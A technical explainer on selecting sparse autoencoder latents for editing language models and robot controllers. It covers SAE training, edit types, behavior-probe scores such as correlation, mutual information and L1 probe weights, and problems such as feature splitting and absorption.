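# Selecting sparse autoencoder latents for editing with behavior probes

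## Sparse autoencoder latents and the choice of which to edit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of another network as a long list of numbers, most of them zero at any one moment. Each number is a *latent*, which many papers call a feature. Researchers built SAEs to find out what language models represent. Some now use them to change what a network does by raising, lowering or switching off a few latents while it runs, without changing its weights. They have done this with language models and robot controllers.

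An SAE has thousands or millions of latents, and its training doesn't identify which ones matter for a given behavior, such as politeness or flying in formation. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call the choice of latents an open problem. A common approach is to measure the behavior, find latents whose activity rises and falls with the measurement, and edit those.

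### From activations to latents

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, called its *activation* and written h below, to the next layer. A language model computes a new activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a robot controller computes one for every time step. The individual numbers in h are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers attribute this to *superposition*, in which the network has more concepts to represent than h has numbers, so each concept gets a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover those directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces their mathematics to decades of earlier work on sparse coding.

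The *encoder*, the first half of an SAE, computes the latents from the activation:

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + aᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the value of latent i, and training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant aᵢ. The maximum turns negative results into zero, so a latent is either silent or positive. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The vector b is a learned constant, and dᵢ is the *decoder direction* of latent i, the vector it adds to the rebuilt activation for each unit of its value. The encoder's weights are a less reliable guide to what a latent stands for. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that weights tuned for detection may reflect more than the signal of interest, so they take the decoder direction as the latent's representation.

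Training adjusts both halves to make a two-part loss small, averaged over many recorded activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared *reconstruction error*. The second is a sparsity penalty, equal to λ times the sum of the latent activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each zᵢ in the penalty by the length of dᵢ. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstructed activation.

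A toy case with two-dimensional activations and an SAE with three latents shows the trade-off. The decoder directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), b is zero, and λ is 0.2. For the activation h = (3.0, 1.25), the latent values with the lowest loss are z = (2, 0, 1.5), which give the reconstruction ĥ = 2 · (1, 0) + 1.5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.9, 1.2). The squared error is 0.0125 and the penalty is 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7, for a total loss of 0.7125. The values z = (2.0625, 0, 1.5625) reconstruct h exactly, but their loss is higher, at 0.725. The penalty therefore shrinks the active latents and leaves a reconstruction error of (0.1, 0.05).

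Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid the shrinkage with an encoder called TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained an SAE of this type on Meta's language model Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's activations have 4,096 numbers each, and the SAE has 65,536 latents, of which 256 are active at a time.

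Other SAEs are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained one with about 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. About 65% of its latents were *dead*, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. Even after dead latents are excluded, millions of candidates remain.

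### Ways to edit a latent

An *edit* is any deliberate change to latents or activations while the network runs. *Steering* is an edit that pushes activations along a chosen direction to strengthen or weaken a behavior. Its simplest form adds a multiple of a decoder direction to the activation, h′ = h + c·dᵢ, and needs no encoder at run time. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) scales dᵢ to length one and applies the edit at every token. To edit several latents jointly, it adds their directions and multiplies the sum by a single strength c.

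Other edits change the latent's value, which changes the activation through the decoder. Scaling multiplies the latent by a factor, and clamping holds it at a fixed value. *Ablation* sets it to zero or to its average. An affine edit multiplies the latent by a gain m and adds an offset c. Because the decoder is linear, these edits all move the activation along the same direction dᵢ and differ only in how far they move it. The last column of the table applies each edit to latent 3 of the toy case, where z₃ = 1.5.

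| Edit | New latent value | Change to the activation | Toy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction | not computed | c·dᵢ | c = 1: (0.6, 0.8) |
| Scaling | α·zᵢ | (α − 1)·zᵢ·dᵢ | α = 2: (0.9, 1.2) |
| Clamping | v | (v − zᵢ)·dᵢ | v = 4: (1.5, 2.0) |
| Ablation to zero | 0 | −zᵢ·dᵢ | (−0.9, −1.2) |
| Affine edit | m·zᵢ + c | ((m − 1)·zᵢ + c)·dᵢ | m = 2, c = 0.5: (1.2, 1.6) |

The choice of edit matters most when a latent is inactive. Latent 2 of the toy case is zero, so scaling does not change it, but an offset or a clamp can activate it. Scaling has the largest effect where a latent is already strongly active, so the edit varies with the input. Adding a fixed multiple of the decoder direction has the same strength everywhere, including where the behavior is not relevant. An affine edit combines scaling with an offset, so it can activate an inactive latent and still vary with the input.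 *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses affine edits to steer flying robots.

### The part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild

Once someone has changed the latents from z to z′, the result has to go back into the network. One option is to replace the activation with the decoded latents, h′ = Dec(z′), where Dec stands for the decoder. The alternative is to add only the change:

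h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Adding the change gives Dec(z′) plus the original error h − ĥ, so it keeps the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the toy case, ablating latent 3 gives (2.0, 0) by replacement and (2.1, 0.05) by adding the change. With no edit, adding the change returns h exactly, but replacement returns ĥ, so the later layers receive a slightly wrong activation.

Whether replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions does harm depends on the network. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this replacement, without editing any latents, in two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA normally completed 68% of its simulated tasks. With the replacement at layer 16, it completed none, even though the SAE reproduced 99.9% of the variance in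 that layer's activations. Its best result at any of the four layers tested was 34.8%. π0.5 stayed above 95% at every layer tested.

Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models produce movements. OpenVLA composes each action from seven tokens, each representing one of 256 bins. A small error can result in the wrong bin, and the mistakes compound from step to step. The failed runs typically ended with the robot almost motionless, seeing the same scene and repeating the same null action. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which tolerate small errors better.

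Explained variance is thus a poor guide to whether replacement is safe, and the better check is to run the network with reconstruction alone. Das and colleagues did this and found that their robots' formation error barely changed, at 0.284 with reconstruction and 0.280 without. The damage was larger in GPT-4, where the reconstruction from Gao and colleagues' biggest SAE raised prediction loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

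Arad et al. and Das et al. replace the activation with the edited reconstruction, while Jin et al., like Jørgensen and Hansen, add only the change to the original activation. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) adds decoder directions directly to the activation to keep out reconstruction error. Experiments that replace the activation need the unedited reconstruction as a baseline, or the effect of reconstruction will be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

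### Probes, and a separate set for each behavior

A *probe* is a test of whether some property can be predicted from a network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) used the name for linear classifiers that take a layer's activations as input and do not affect the network's training. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers used such classifiers to test whether a layer held information about sentence length or syntactic category. In 2019 Dalvi and colleagues used the classifier's weights to pick out individual neurons.

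A *behavior measure* is a number or label that records how far a run or an answer shows the target behavior, such as a robot's speed or whether a chatbot refused a request. A *behavior probe* tests how well a latent or an activation predicts that measure, and is often a simple correlation. Jørgensen and Hansen regard an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. On this view, selecting latents by behavior means finding the probes whose missing label is the target behavior.

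The search is *post-hoc*, meaning that it happens after the SAE is trained. The behavior plays no part in that training, because the loss above rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity. One SAE can therefore serve many behaviors, each with its own selected set of latents. Das and colleagues trained a single SAE on their flight controller and selected three sets of its latents, for speed, formation and avoiding cameras. A further behavior would require another round of scoring but no new SAE.

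Searching a trained SAE for a suitable latent can fail, because its latents may not cover everything the network represents. *AlignSAE* (2025) instead ties particular latents to named concepts during training. This removes the search, but someone has to name the concepts in advance, and the constraint made reconstruction worse in the middle layers of the model tested.

Post-hoc selection also has the main weakness of probing, which is that a network may not use the information a probe finds in it (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that observed activations alone generally do not determine the size or sign of an edit's effect.

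### Why only a few latents

The simplest reason to edit only a few latents is that the editor has fewer numbers to set. An affine edit needs two numbers per latent, so editing ten latents takes twenty numbers at every token, while editing all the latents in Morise's SAE would take 131,072. The editor for the flying robots learns by trial and error, so it would have to find good values for all 131,072 from a reward that arrives only after the robot has moved.

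Editing a small set may also have fewer side effects, because the unselected latents keep their values. Morise found that a model's text became less fluent as steering grew stronger, so there is good reason to use the available strength on directions that serve the purpose. But editing even one latent can greatly reduce performance. When Jin and colleagues ablated single high-ranking latents in the part of π0.5 that generates movements, success dropped from 96% to between zero and 15%, depending on the layer and the ranking.

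People can also inspect a short list by looking up the inputs that activate each latent and judging whether it plausibly belongs to the behavior. Morise considers this unrealistic for a whole SAE. A short list makes it easier to find out which latent was responsible when an edit works or fails. Jin and colleagues edited one latent at a time for that reason.

### The pipeline in outline

The work runs in roughly the same order whatever the network. The study by Jin and colleagues serves as the example here.

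1. *Record.* Run the unedited network and store its activations together with what it did. Jin and colleagues recorded 50 rollouts per task, a *rollout* being one recorded run of a controller or agent in its environment.
2. *Encode.* Train an SAE on the stored activations, or take a published one, and compute the latents. The SAEs for OpenVLA had 32,768 latents, with about 64 active at a time.
3. *Measure the behavior.* Jin and colleagues traced the path of the robot's hand, marked the key moments in its motion, and grouped those that recurred across rollouts into events such as a grasp or a release.
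4. *Score.* Give every latent that is not dead a number for how closely it tracks the measure. Their main score was high for a latent that spiked at an event, or switched to a new level there.
5. *Select.* Keep the best few. They kept five per set of tasks for OpenVLA and three for π0.5.
6. *Edit.* They ablated each selected latent in turn, adding only the change.
7. *Evaluate.* Run the edited network and compare it with the unedited one. Jin and colleagues also ablated latents picked at random, to see whether the scores had told them anything.

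*Selection data* are the prompts or rollouts used to choose the latents, their number or the strength of the edit. *Evaluation data* are those used to score the finished edit. The two can easily overlap. Morise built steering vectors from one part of a collection of debate arguments and tested them on 200 samples from a separate part, which keeps the choice of latents separate from the test. However, each score in the main comparison is the best achieved across several strengths on those same 200 samples, so the evaluation data were also used to choose the strength.

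## Scoring latents against a measure of behavior

To score a latent, a researcher needs a behavior measure, y, and the latent's value, z, for each sample. A sample can be a prompt, an answer, a rollout or a single time step. Each scoring formula summarizes how y and z vary together across samples. The meaning of the score depends on both the formula and how the researcher obtained the values.

### Choosing the behavior measure

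A robot simulator logs positions and velocities at every step, which gives a continuous measure of behavior. For speed, Das and colleagues used the robots' velocity components and overall speed. For formation, they measured how closely each group of four robots matched a square, and the spacing between them. Camera avoidance was harder because the controller's training had included no cameras and its activations did not represent them directly. They instead used proxies such as sideways motion, changes of heading and distance from obstacles. A latent that scores well on such a proxy tracks turning, whether or not the robot is turning away from a camera.

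Questions with known answers let us label each response right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) scores latents against these labels, and *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) uses a label derived from correctness. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* uses the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer. This measure is finer because it separates near misses from cases where the model gave the answer almost no probability.

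Contrasting pairs of texts are another common source of labels. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each question with a safe answer and with an unsafe one, and runs the model on both texts. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the same prompt with and without an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. In both designs the label describes the input text, and the model need not generate anything. A latent that separates the two groups may therefore respond to unsafe text without helping to generate it.

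In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) give a model passages that contradict facts it has memorized, then label each prompt by whether the model's answer follows the passage or its memory. Every prompt contains a conflict, so a latent that only detects conflicts will not separate the two groups.

Samples can also differ in ways unrelated to the behavior. He et al. found that a steering vector built from one wording of an instruction barely worked once they rephrased the instruction, so they wrote six versions of each instruction, some in other languages, and looked for latents that respond to all of them. Mixing tasks causes a similar problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* reports that when prompts with different answers and lengths were pooled, the differences between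 those groups typically made up most of the measured association. The paper avoids this by computing the association only among prompts with the same task, answer and length.

### Where to read a latent, and how to pool the readings

An answer usually has only one behavior label but many tokens, each with its own latent values. Anthropic researchers note in the Transformer Circuits Thread that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations. Scoring a latent therefore requires choosing which tokens to count and how to combine their values into a single number.

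Zhao and colleagues read each latent once, at the last token of the prompt, because the model uses the activation there to produce the first token of its answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues do the same in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026). A single reading needs no pooling, but it misses anything that happens later in a long answer. Cho and colleagues read the generated tokens instead. They argue that activations on the prompt reflect how the model processes its input, while steering is meant to change the output.

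When a latent is read at several tokens, the usual ways to summarize its values are the mean and the maximum. The choice can change the ranking. Suppose one latent reaches 8 on a single token of a 200-token answer and is zero elsewhere, while another stays at 0.1 throughout. The first has a mean of 0.04 and a maximum of 8, so it ranks below the second by mean and above it by maximum.

The choice of pooling method can make a large difference. Cho and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 2 2B with latents chosen under each method and tested it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The unsteered model refused 44.6% of them. Refusals rose to 67.5% with maximum pooling and fell to zero with mean pooling, which the researchers attribute to averaging away sparse signals. On multiple-choice questions with one-token answers, the two methods gave identical results because there was only one value to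 pool. The pooled values also set the strength of the edit, so the HarmBench result doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of latents.

The maximum tends to be higher for longer answers, because they offer more chances of a high value. If answers that show the behavior tend to be longer, many unrelated latents will appear to track it. A third option is to average the activations before encoding them. Researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread experimented with SAEs that take activations averaged over a whole conversation turn, which gives one value per latent for each turn.

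### Why neighboring time steps are not independent samples

A rollout of 1,500 time steps has 1,500 rows, but they don't amount to 1,500 separate observations. A robot's speed barely changes from one step to the next, so each row mostly repeats the row before it. When two series each depend on their own past in a way that fades steadily, a standard approximation for the number of independent samples they are worth is

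effective n ≈ n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

where a and b are the correlations of each series with itself one step later. With a and b both at 0.98, the 1,500 steps are worth about 30 independent samples. Two unrelated series would then typically show a correlation of about 0.18 in one direction or the other, compared with 0.03 if the steps were independent. A latent that flickers on and off does less harm. With b at 0.5, the same rollout is worth about 510 samples.

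One remedy is to pool each rollout into a single row. This discards how the latent varies within the rollout, which matters if the behavior changes from moment to moment, as speed does. The alternative is to keep the time steps but split the data only by whole rollouts, so that neighboring steps never end up in different parts. Robots that fly in the same rollout should also stay in the same part, because they react to one another. Tokens in a text raise the same problem as time steps, and a score that weights every token equally also gives a 400-token text ten times the weight of a 40-token one.

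### Correlation and the difference in means

The most common score is the Pearson correlation,

rᵢ = cov(zᵢ, y) / (sd(zᵢ) × sd(y))

where cov is the covariance and sd the standard deviation. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relation. Multiplying a latent by a constant leaves its correlation unchanged, which is convenient because latents differ widely in their typical values. It's also cheap. Cho and colleagues compute it from running totals, so they never have to store the activations.

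The correlation depends heavily on how often a latent fires. Take 1,000 prompts, of which 500 show the behavior. A rare latent fires on 20 prompts (2%), all of them with the behavior. A common latent fires on 300 of the 500 prompts with the behavior (60%) and on 200 of the 500 without it (40%). If each latent has a single value whenever it fires, the formula reduces to

r = (p − q) / (2√(m(1 − m)))

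where p is the share of prompts with the behavior on which the latent fires, q is the share without the behavior, and m is the share of all prompts. For the rare latent, p is 0.04, q is 0 and m is 0.02, so r = 0.04 / 0.28 = 0.14. For the common one, r = 0.2 / 1 = 0.20. The common latent ranks higher, although 40% of its firings occur without the behavior and none of the rare latent's do.

A latent that fires rarely can't score high, even if it fires only with the behavior. In this setting, such a latent has a correlation of √(m/(1 − m)), where m is the fraction of all prompts on which it fires, so it would need to fire on 3.8% of them to reach 0.20. Whether the low ranking is a mistake depends on the planned edit. Ablating or scaling the rare latent would have no effect on 480 of the 500 prompts with the behavior, which is a good reason to rank it low. Its decoder direction can be added on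 any prompt, so its precision may matter more for that edit.

The *difference in means* is simpler:

Δaᵢ = mean of zᵢ with the behavior − mean of zᵢ without it

Unlike the correlation, the difference in mean activation depends on the size of the values. If the rare latent has a value of 10 when it fires and the common latent a value of 1, the differences are 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 and 0.20 × 1 = 0.2, so the rare latent now has the larger difference.

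For a label y with two values, the difference in means equals the covariance of z and y divided by the variance of y. The correlation equals the same covariance divided by both standard deviations. Dividing the covariance by the variance of z instead gives the slope of a linear probe fitted to that one latent. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* points out that, for a given latent and label, either score determines this slope up to a rescaling. The two scores can therefore disagree only when used to compare latents.

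Other scores use different divisors. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which ranks individual neurons rather than latents, lists the F-statistic, the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. With two groups, it gives the same order as the absolute correlation. Morise compares against SDCV, which divides the absolute difference in means by the sum of the two groups' variances. Variance grows with the square of a latent's values, so SDCV falls as the values grow. The common latent scores 0.42, while the rare one scores 0.10 if it fires at 10 and 1.04 if it fires at 1, so changing only the scale of the rare latent's values can change which of the two ranks higher.

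### Firing frequency, SAIF and STA

Some scores ignore how strongly a latent fires and ask only how often. The *difference in firing frequency* is

Δfᵢ = share of samples with the behavior on which latent i fires − share without it

which is 0.04 for the rare latent and 0.20 for the common one.

The result depends on what counts as a sample. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) treats each token as a sample. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) takes the maximum over a prompt's tokens, so the prompt counts once if the latent fires anywhere in it. Wang and colleagues average the latent's activation over an answer's tokens and count the answer if the average is above zero. Activations are never negative, so the answer also counts once if the latent fires anywhere in it.

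Counting the answers in which a latent fires makes the score depend on answer length again. Suppose a latent fires on a random 1% of tokens, whatever the text is about, and that refusals run to 50 tokens and harmful answers to 200. The latent will fire at least once in 39% of the refusals and 87% of the harmful answers, a difference due entirely to length. Counting tokens gives 1% for both groups, but it treats neighboring tokens as separate samples.

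SAIF, the method of He and colleagues, uses its matched prompts more directly. For each latent it counts the pairs in which the instruction switches the latent on:

Cⱼ = (pairs in which latent j is off without the instruction and on with it) / N

N is the number of pairs, 800 in their experiments. SAIF scores a latent by Cⱼ, the share of pairs in which it switches on, and ignores the share in which it switches off. The difference in frequency is the first share minus the second, so SAIF's method is not quite the same as choosing the latents that differ most in frequency, which is how Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) describe it in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. A latent unrelated to the instruction, which fires on a random half of the prompts with or without it, switches on in a quarter of the pairs and scores 0.25. A latent that does depend on the instruction,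 never firing without it and firing on a quarter of the prompts with it, gets the same score.

Steering Target Atoms (STA), the method of Wang and colleagues, combines the differences in mean and in frequency. It keeps latent j only if

Δaⱼ ≥ α and Δfⱼ ≥ β

In their main experiments, they set each threshold so that the top 35% of latents pass it. A few very large activations can produce a big difference in means, and frequency counts weak activations the same as strong ones. Requiring both conditions screens out latents that meet only one, including latents that are rare but precise. With α and β both at 0.1, the common latent in the example passes, and the rare one fails because its difference in frequency is only 0.04.

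### Mutual information

Zhao and colleagues' method, SpARE, scores each latent by its *mutual information* with the behavior, which is the amount that knowing the latent's value reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z) P(y))]

The sum runs over all combinations of a latent value and a label, and it is zero only if the two are independent. With base-2 logarithms and equally frequent labels, its maximum is one bit. The rare latent scores 0.020 bits and the common one 0.029, so the common latent again ranks first.

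Mutual information can detect relations that a correlation misses. For example, a latent might always be 1 when the behavior is absent, and be 0 half the time and 2 the other half when it is present. The mean is 1 in both groups, so the correlation and the difference in means are zero. But the latent predicts the label perfectly and has the full one bit of mutual information with it.

Such a latent is awkward to edit because neither raising nor lowering it corresponds to more of the behavior. Mutual information has no sign, so SpARE uses the difference in means to determine direction. If the latent is higher on average when the model follows the passage, SpARE treats it as promoting that behavior, and otherwise as promoting answers from memory. Sampling noise would determine the direction for a latent like the imaginary one.

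The score is also harder to estimate than a correlation, because it depends on the whole distribution of the latent's values. Zhao and colleagues estimate it with a standard routine for continuous values and discrete labels. Their control over the model improved as they raised the number of examples from 8 to 128, but only slightly after that. A latent that fires on 2% of prompts would fire on two or three of 128 examples, too few to judge it by any of these scores.

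### The weights of an L1-penalized probe

The scores so far look at one latent at a time. The alternative is to train a single classifier that predicts the behavior from all the latents, and to rank them by the size of their weights. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) gives the loss, here with latents in place of neurons, as

loss = −Σ log P(y | z) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

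The first term is small when the classifier gives the correct labels a high probability. The second is an L1 penalty that pushes most of the weights w to exactly zero. The constant λ controls how many stay nonzero. In an earlier post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers used this penalty to train classifiers on SAE latents and chose its strength using held-out validation data.

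Fitting the latents jointly removes duplicates. If two latents always have the same value, each has the same correlation with the behavior, and a ranking by correlation would list both. The classifier needs only one of them. The loss is the same however the classifier divides a given total weight between the two, so the data don't determine which one it keeps. A zero weight therefore doesn't show that a latent is unrelated to the behavior. The penalty also favors latents with large values, which need smaller weights for the same effect, so it makes sense to put all latents on a common scale first.

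A large weight can also be misleading. Suppose latent 1 equals y + u, where y is the behavior label and u is the strength of an unrelated topic, and latent 2 equals u. Subtracting latent 2 from latent 1 recovers the label exactly, so a good classifier gives latent 2 a substantial negative weight. But latent 2 is uncorrelated with the behavior and gets this weight only because it cancels noise in latent 1, so the weight is not a reason to edit it.

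Joint and separate scoring can produce very different lists. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compared L1 selection, which scores neurons jointly, with a ranking of neurons by how well each one alone separates human from machine text, and found that the lists were largely different. For four of the text generators tested, L1 selection kept 58 to 74 neurons, and a detector restricted to them lost at most 0.11 percentage points of performance. The single-neuron ranking kept 238 to 784 neurons, and a detector restricted to those lost 0.52 to 6.90 points.

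This advantage seems limited to short lists. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that, for very short lists, the top neurons from an L1 probe predicted a concept better than those with the largest difference in means. The difference in means generally overtook the L1 probe somewhere between five and ten neurons. Both comparisons concern prediction from ordinary neurons, so they don't show which score finds better SAE latents to edit.

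### How the scores compare in steering

Liu and colleagues compared four of these scores by steering Meta's Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The tasks were to make the model follow either a passage or its own memory when the two conflict, to change the sentiment of a text, and to make a text less toxic. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Score | Llama: conflict | Llama: sentiment | Llama: toxicity | Gemma: conflict | Gemma: sentiment | Gemma: toxicity |
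|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Difference in means | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| SAIF | 68.9 | 47.4 | 73.1 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 72.9 |
| STA | 70.0 | 45.1 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| SpARE | 69.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 |

Steering with any of the four scores beat no steering, but no score was best on every task and model. On knowledge conflicts, the task for which Zhao and colleagues designed SpARE, the scores were within 1.5 points of one another on each model, which is about the variation between random seeds. The differences were larger on sentiment, but the order depended on the model. SpARE was best on Llama and worst on Gemma, and STA was the reverse. The plain difference in means was competitive with the more elaborate scores, and it was best on toxicity for both models.

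### The split-stable score

A correlation computed on all the data at once can come mostly from a few unusual rollouts. To guard against this, Das and colleagues divide the rollouts into several splits, compute the correlation in each, and subtract a penalty for inconsistency:

Sⱼ = mean of |rⱼ| over the splits − standard deviation of |rⱼ| over the splits

They introduced this score to choose latents for their flying robots. The score also accounts for the dependence between time steps, because each split consists of whole trajectories.

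Suppose that in four splits one latent has absolute correlations of 0.62, 0.10, 0.58 and 0.14. The mean is 0.36 and the standard deviation 0.24, so the score is 0.12. A second latent has 0.30, 0.34, 0.28 and 0.32, with a mean of 0.31, a standard deviation of 0.02 and a score of 0.29. The plain mean would put the first latent ahead. The split-stable score puts the second well ahead, because its relation to the behavior is about equally strong in every split. (These figures divide by the number of splits in the standard deviation. Dividing by one fewer gives 0.08 and 0.28, and the same order.)

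The formula drops the sign of each correlation before comparing the splits, so the score doesn't penalize a latent whose relationship to the behavior reverses between splits. A latent with a correlation of +0.4 in half the splits and −0.4 in the rest has an absolute correlation of 0.4 in every split. Its standard deviation is therefore zero, and it scores the full 0.4, above the steady latent at 0.29. Yet if the splits are alike in size and spread, its correlation over all the data is close to zero. Dropping the sign also raises the scores of unrelated latents, whose correlations scatter on both sides of zero, and among thousands of latents a few will score well by chance.

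This problem goes away if we take the absolute value only after averaging the signed correlations, then subtract their standard deviation. The latent that reverses then scores 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, and the steady one stays at 0.29 if its correlations all have the same sign. A latent that reverses may still be useful for an edit that adapts to the situation. If the sign depends on something the editor can observe, such as whether an obstacle is near, the edit could raise the latent in one case and lower it in the other. A fixed edit would strengthen the behavior in some rollouts and weaken it in others, even if the latent controls it.

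## From a ranking to a compact set

Scoring ranks the latents, but someone still has to decide which to edit. The usual method is *top-K selection*, which keeps the K latents with the best scores. K varies widely. Jin and colleagues kept three or five, while some language-model studies keep hundreds.

Top-K selection finds the best set of a given size if each latent adds a fixed amount to the edit's effect, regardless of which others are in the set, and higher-scoring latents add more. This condition fails when two latents carry the same information and the later layers need only one of them. Ablating either latent alone then changes nothing, but ablating both removes the behavior. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) studies such interactions by removing the contributions of different subsets of the most active latents on a prompt and recording how the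 model's behavior changes.

### Feature splitting

Latents overlap partly because a concept that has one latent in a small SAE often has several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which is called *feature splitting*. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it with a simple task, naming the first letter of a word. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on single words and trained a *dense probe* for each letter, a linear classifier that uses every number in the activation. They then looked for the SAE latent that detected the same letter, in SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

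Chanin and colleagues tried two ways of finding the latent for a letter. Cosine matching picks the latent whose encoder direction is most nearly parallel to the dense probe. One-latent sparse probing trains an L1-penalized probe on all the latents and keeps the one with the largest positive weight. The results were nearly identical because most letters had one or two latents that stood out, and Chanin and colleagues expect any reasonable method to find the same latent in such cases. But the chosen latents were worse than the dense probes at recognizing letters in every SAE, and a better selection method would not have closed that gap.

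One reason to keep more than one latent is that an SAE can split a concept across several. In one SAE, the letter L had two latents, one for words with a lowercase l and one for words with a capital L. Chanin and colleagues detect splits by adding latents to a probe one at a time and measuring its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of true cases it detects. They count any rise above 0.03 as a split. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. An editor who kept only the top latent for L would miss either the capitalized words or the lowercase ones.

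### Absorption

*Absorption* is harder to notice than a split like this, because a latent seems to represent a general concept but does not fire on some inputs where a more specific latent fires instead. In one of the SAEs, latent 6510 fires on words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

Chanin and colleagues checked whether latent 1085 also signals to the model that the word starts with S. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the dense probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it weakened the model's preference for the answer S far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the part of its direction that lies along the probe,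 ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose that 25% of inputs start with S, that 5% are the word "short", and that the two concepts have orthogonal directions of length one. If each concept has its own latent, "short" activates two latents and every other S-word activates one. The average sum of latent values is then 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30. If the "short" latent's decoder direction includes both concepts, the S latent can stay off for that word, and the average falls to 0.25. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favors absorption. Absorption still lowers the penalty when each latent's value is weighted by the length of its decoder direction, as Templeton and colleagues do. The combined direction has length √2, so the average penalty is 0.27, compared with 0.30 for separate latents.

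Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies and found this arrangement. They also found it in a variant of TopK, which has no sparsity penalty but can use the freed latent to reconstruct something else. Every language-model SAE they tested showed absorption, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones.

This is a problem for top-K selection because the "short" latent fires on too few S-words to score well. The list leaves it out, and an edit to the S latent does not affect the word "short". Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for a random other letter to its usual value. In the best layers this often changed the model's answer, but the effect varied widely between words, from a complete change to none. Absorption would explain that pattern, although the experiment does not establish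 that it is the cause.

Newer SAEs reduce the problem. Matryoshka SAEs train nested sets of latents of increasing size inside one autoencoder, so the smallest set has to stay general. This substantially reduces both splitting and absorption, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *Tree SAE* (2026) finds that Matryoshka SAEs and its own tree-structured design do better than TopK SAEs on both. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a milder form of absorption that remains in Matryoshka SAEs, where the general latent stays on but tends to fire more weakly the more strongly the specific one fires.

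### What happens as K grows

If a concept is spread over many latents, a larger K should capture more of it. Liu and colleagues tested this on knowledge conflicts, sentiment and toxicity by raising K from 100 to 1,500 in steps of 100, using the four scores compared earlier (difference in means, SAIF, STA and SpARE). Their steering vector is a sum of decoder directions, each multiplied by the latent's average value, with a minus sign for latents that favor the unwanted behavior.

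As K grew, success generally rose quickly and then leveled off or fell, and no score gave results that kept improving. Liu and colleagues conclude that beyond some point, latents with little or negative effect outweigh the useful ones. Edit strength may also contribute, because adding latents usually makes the steering vector longer. A larger K then also means a stronger edit, unless someone lowers the strength to compensate.

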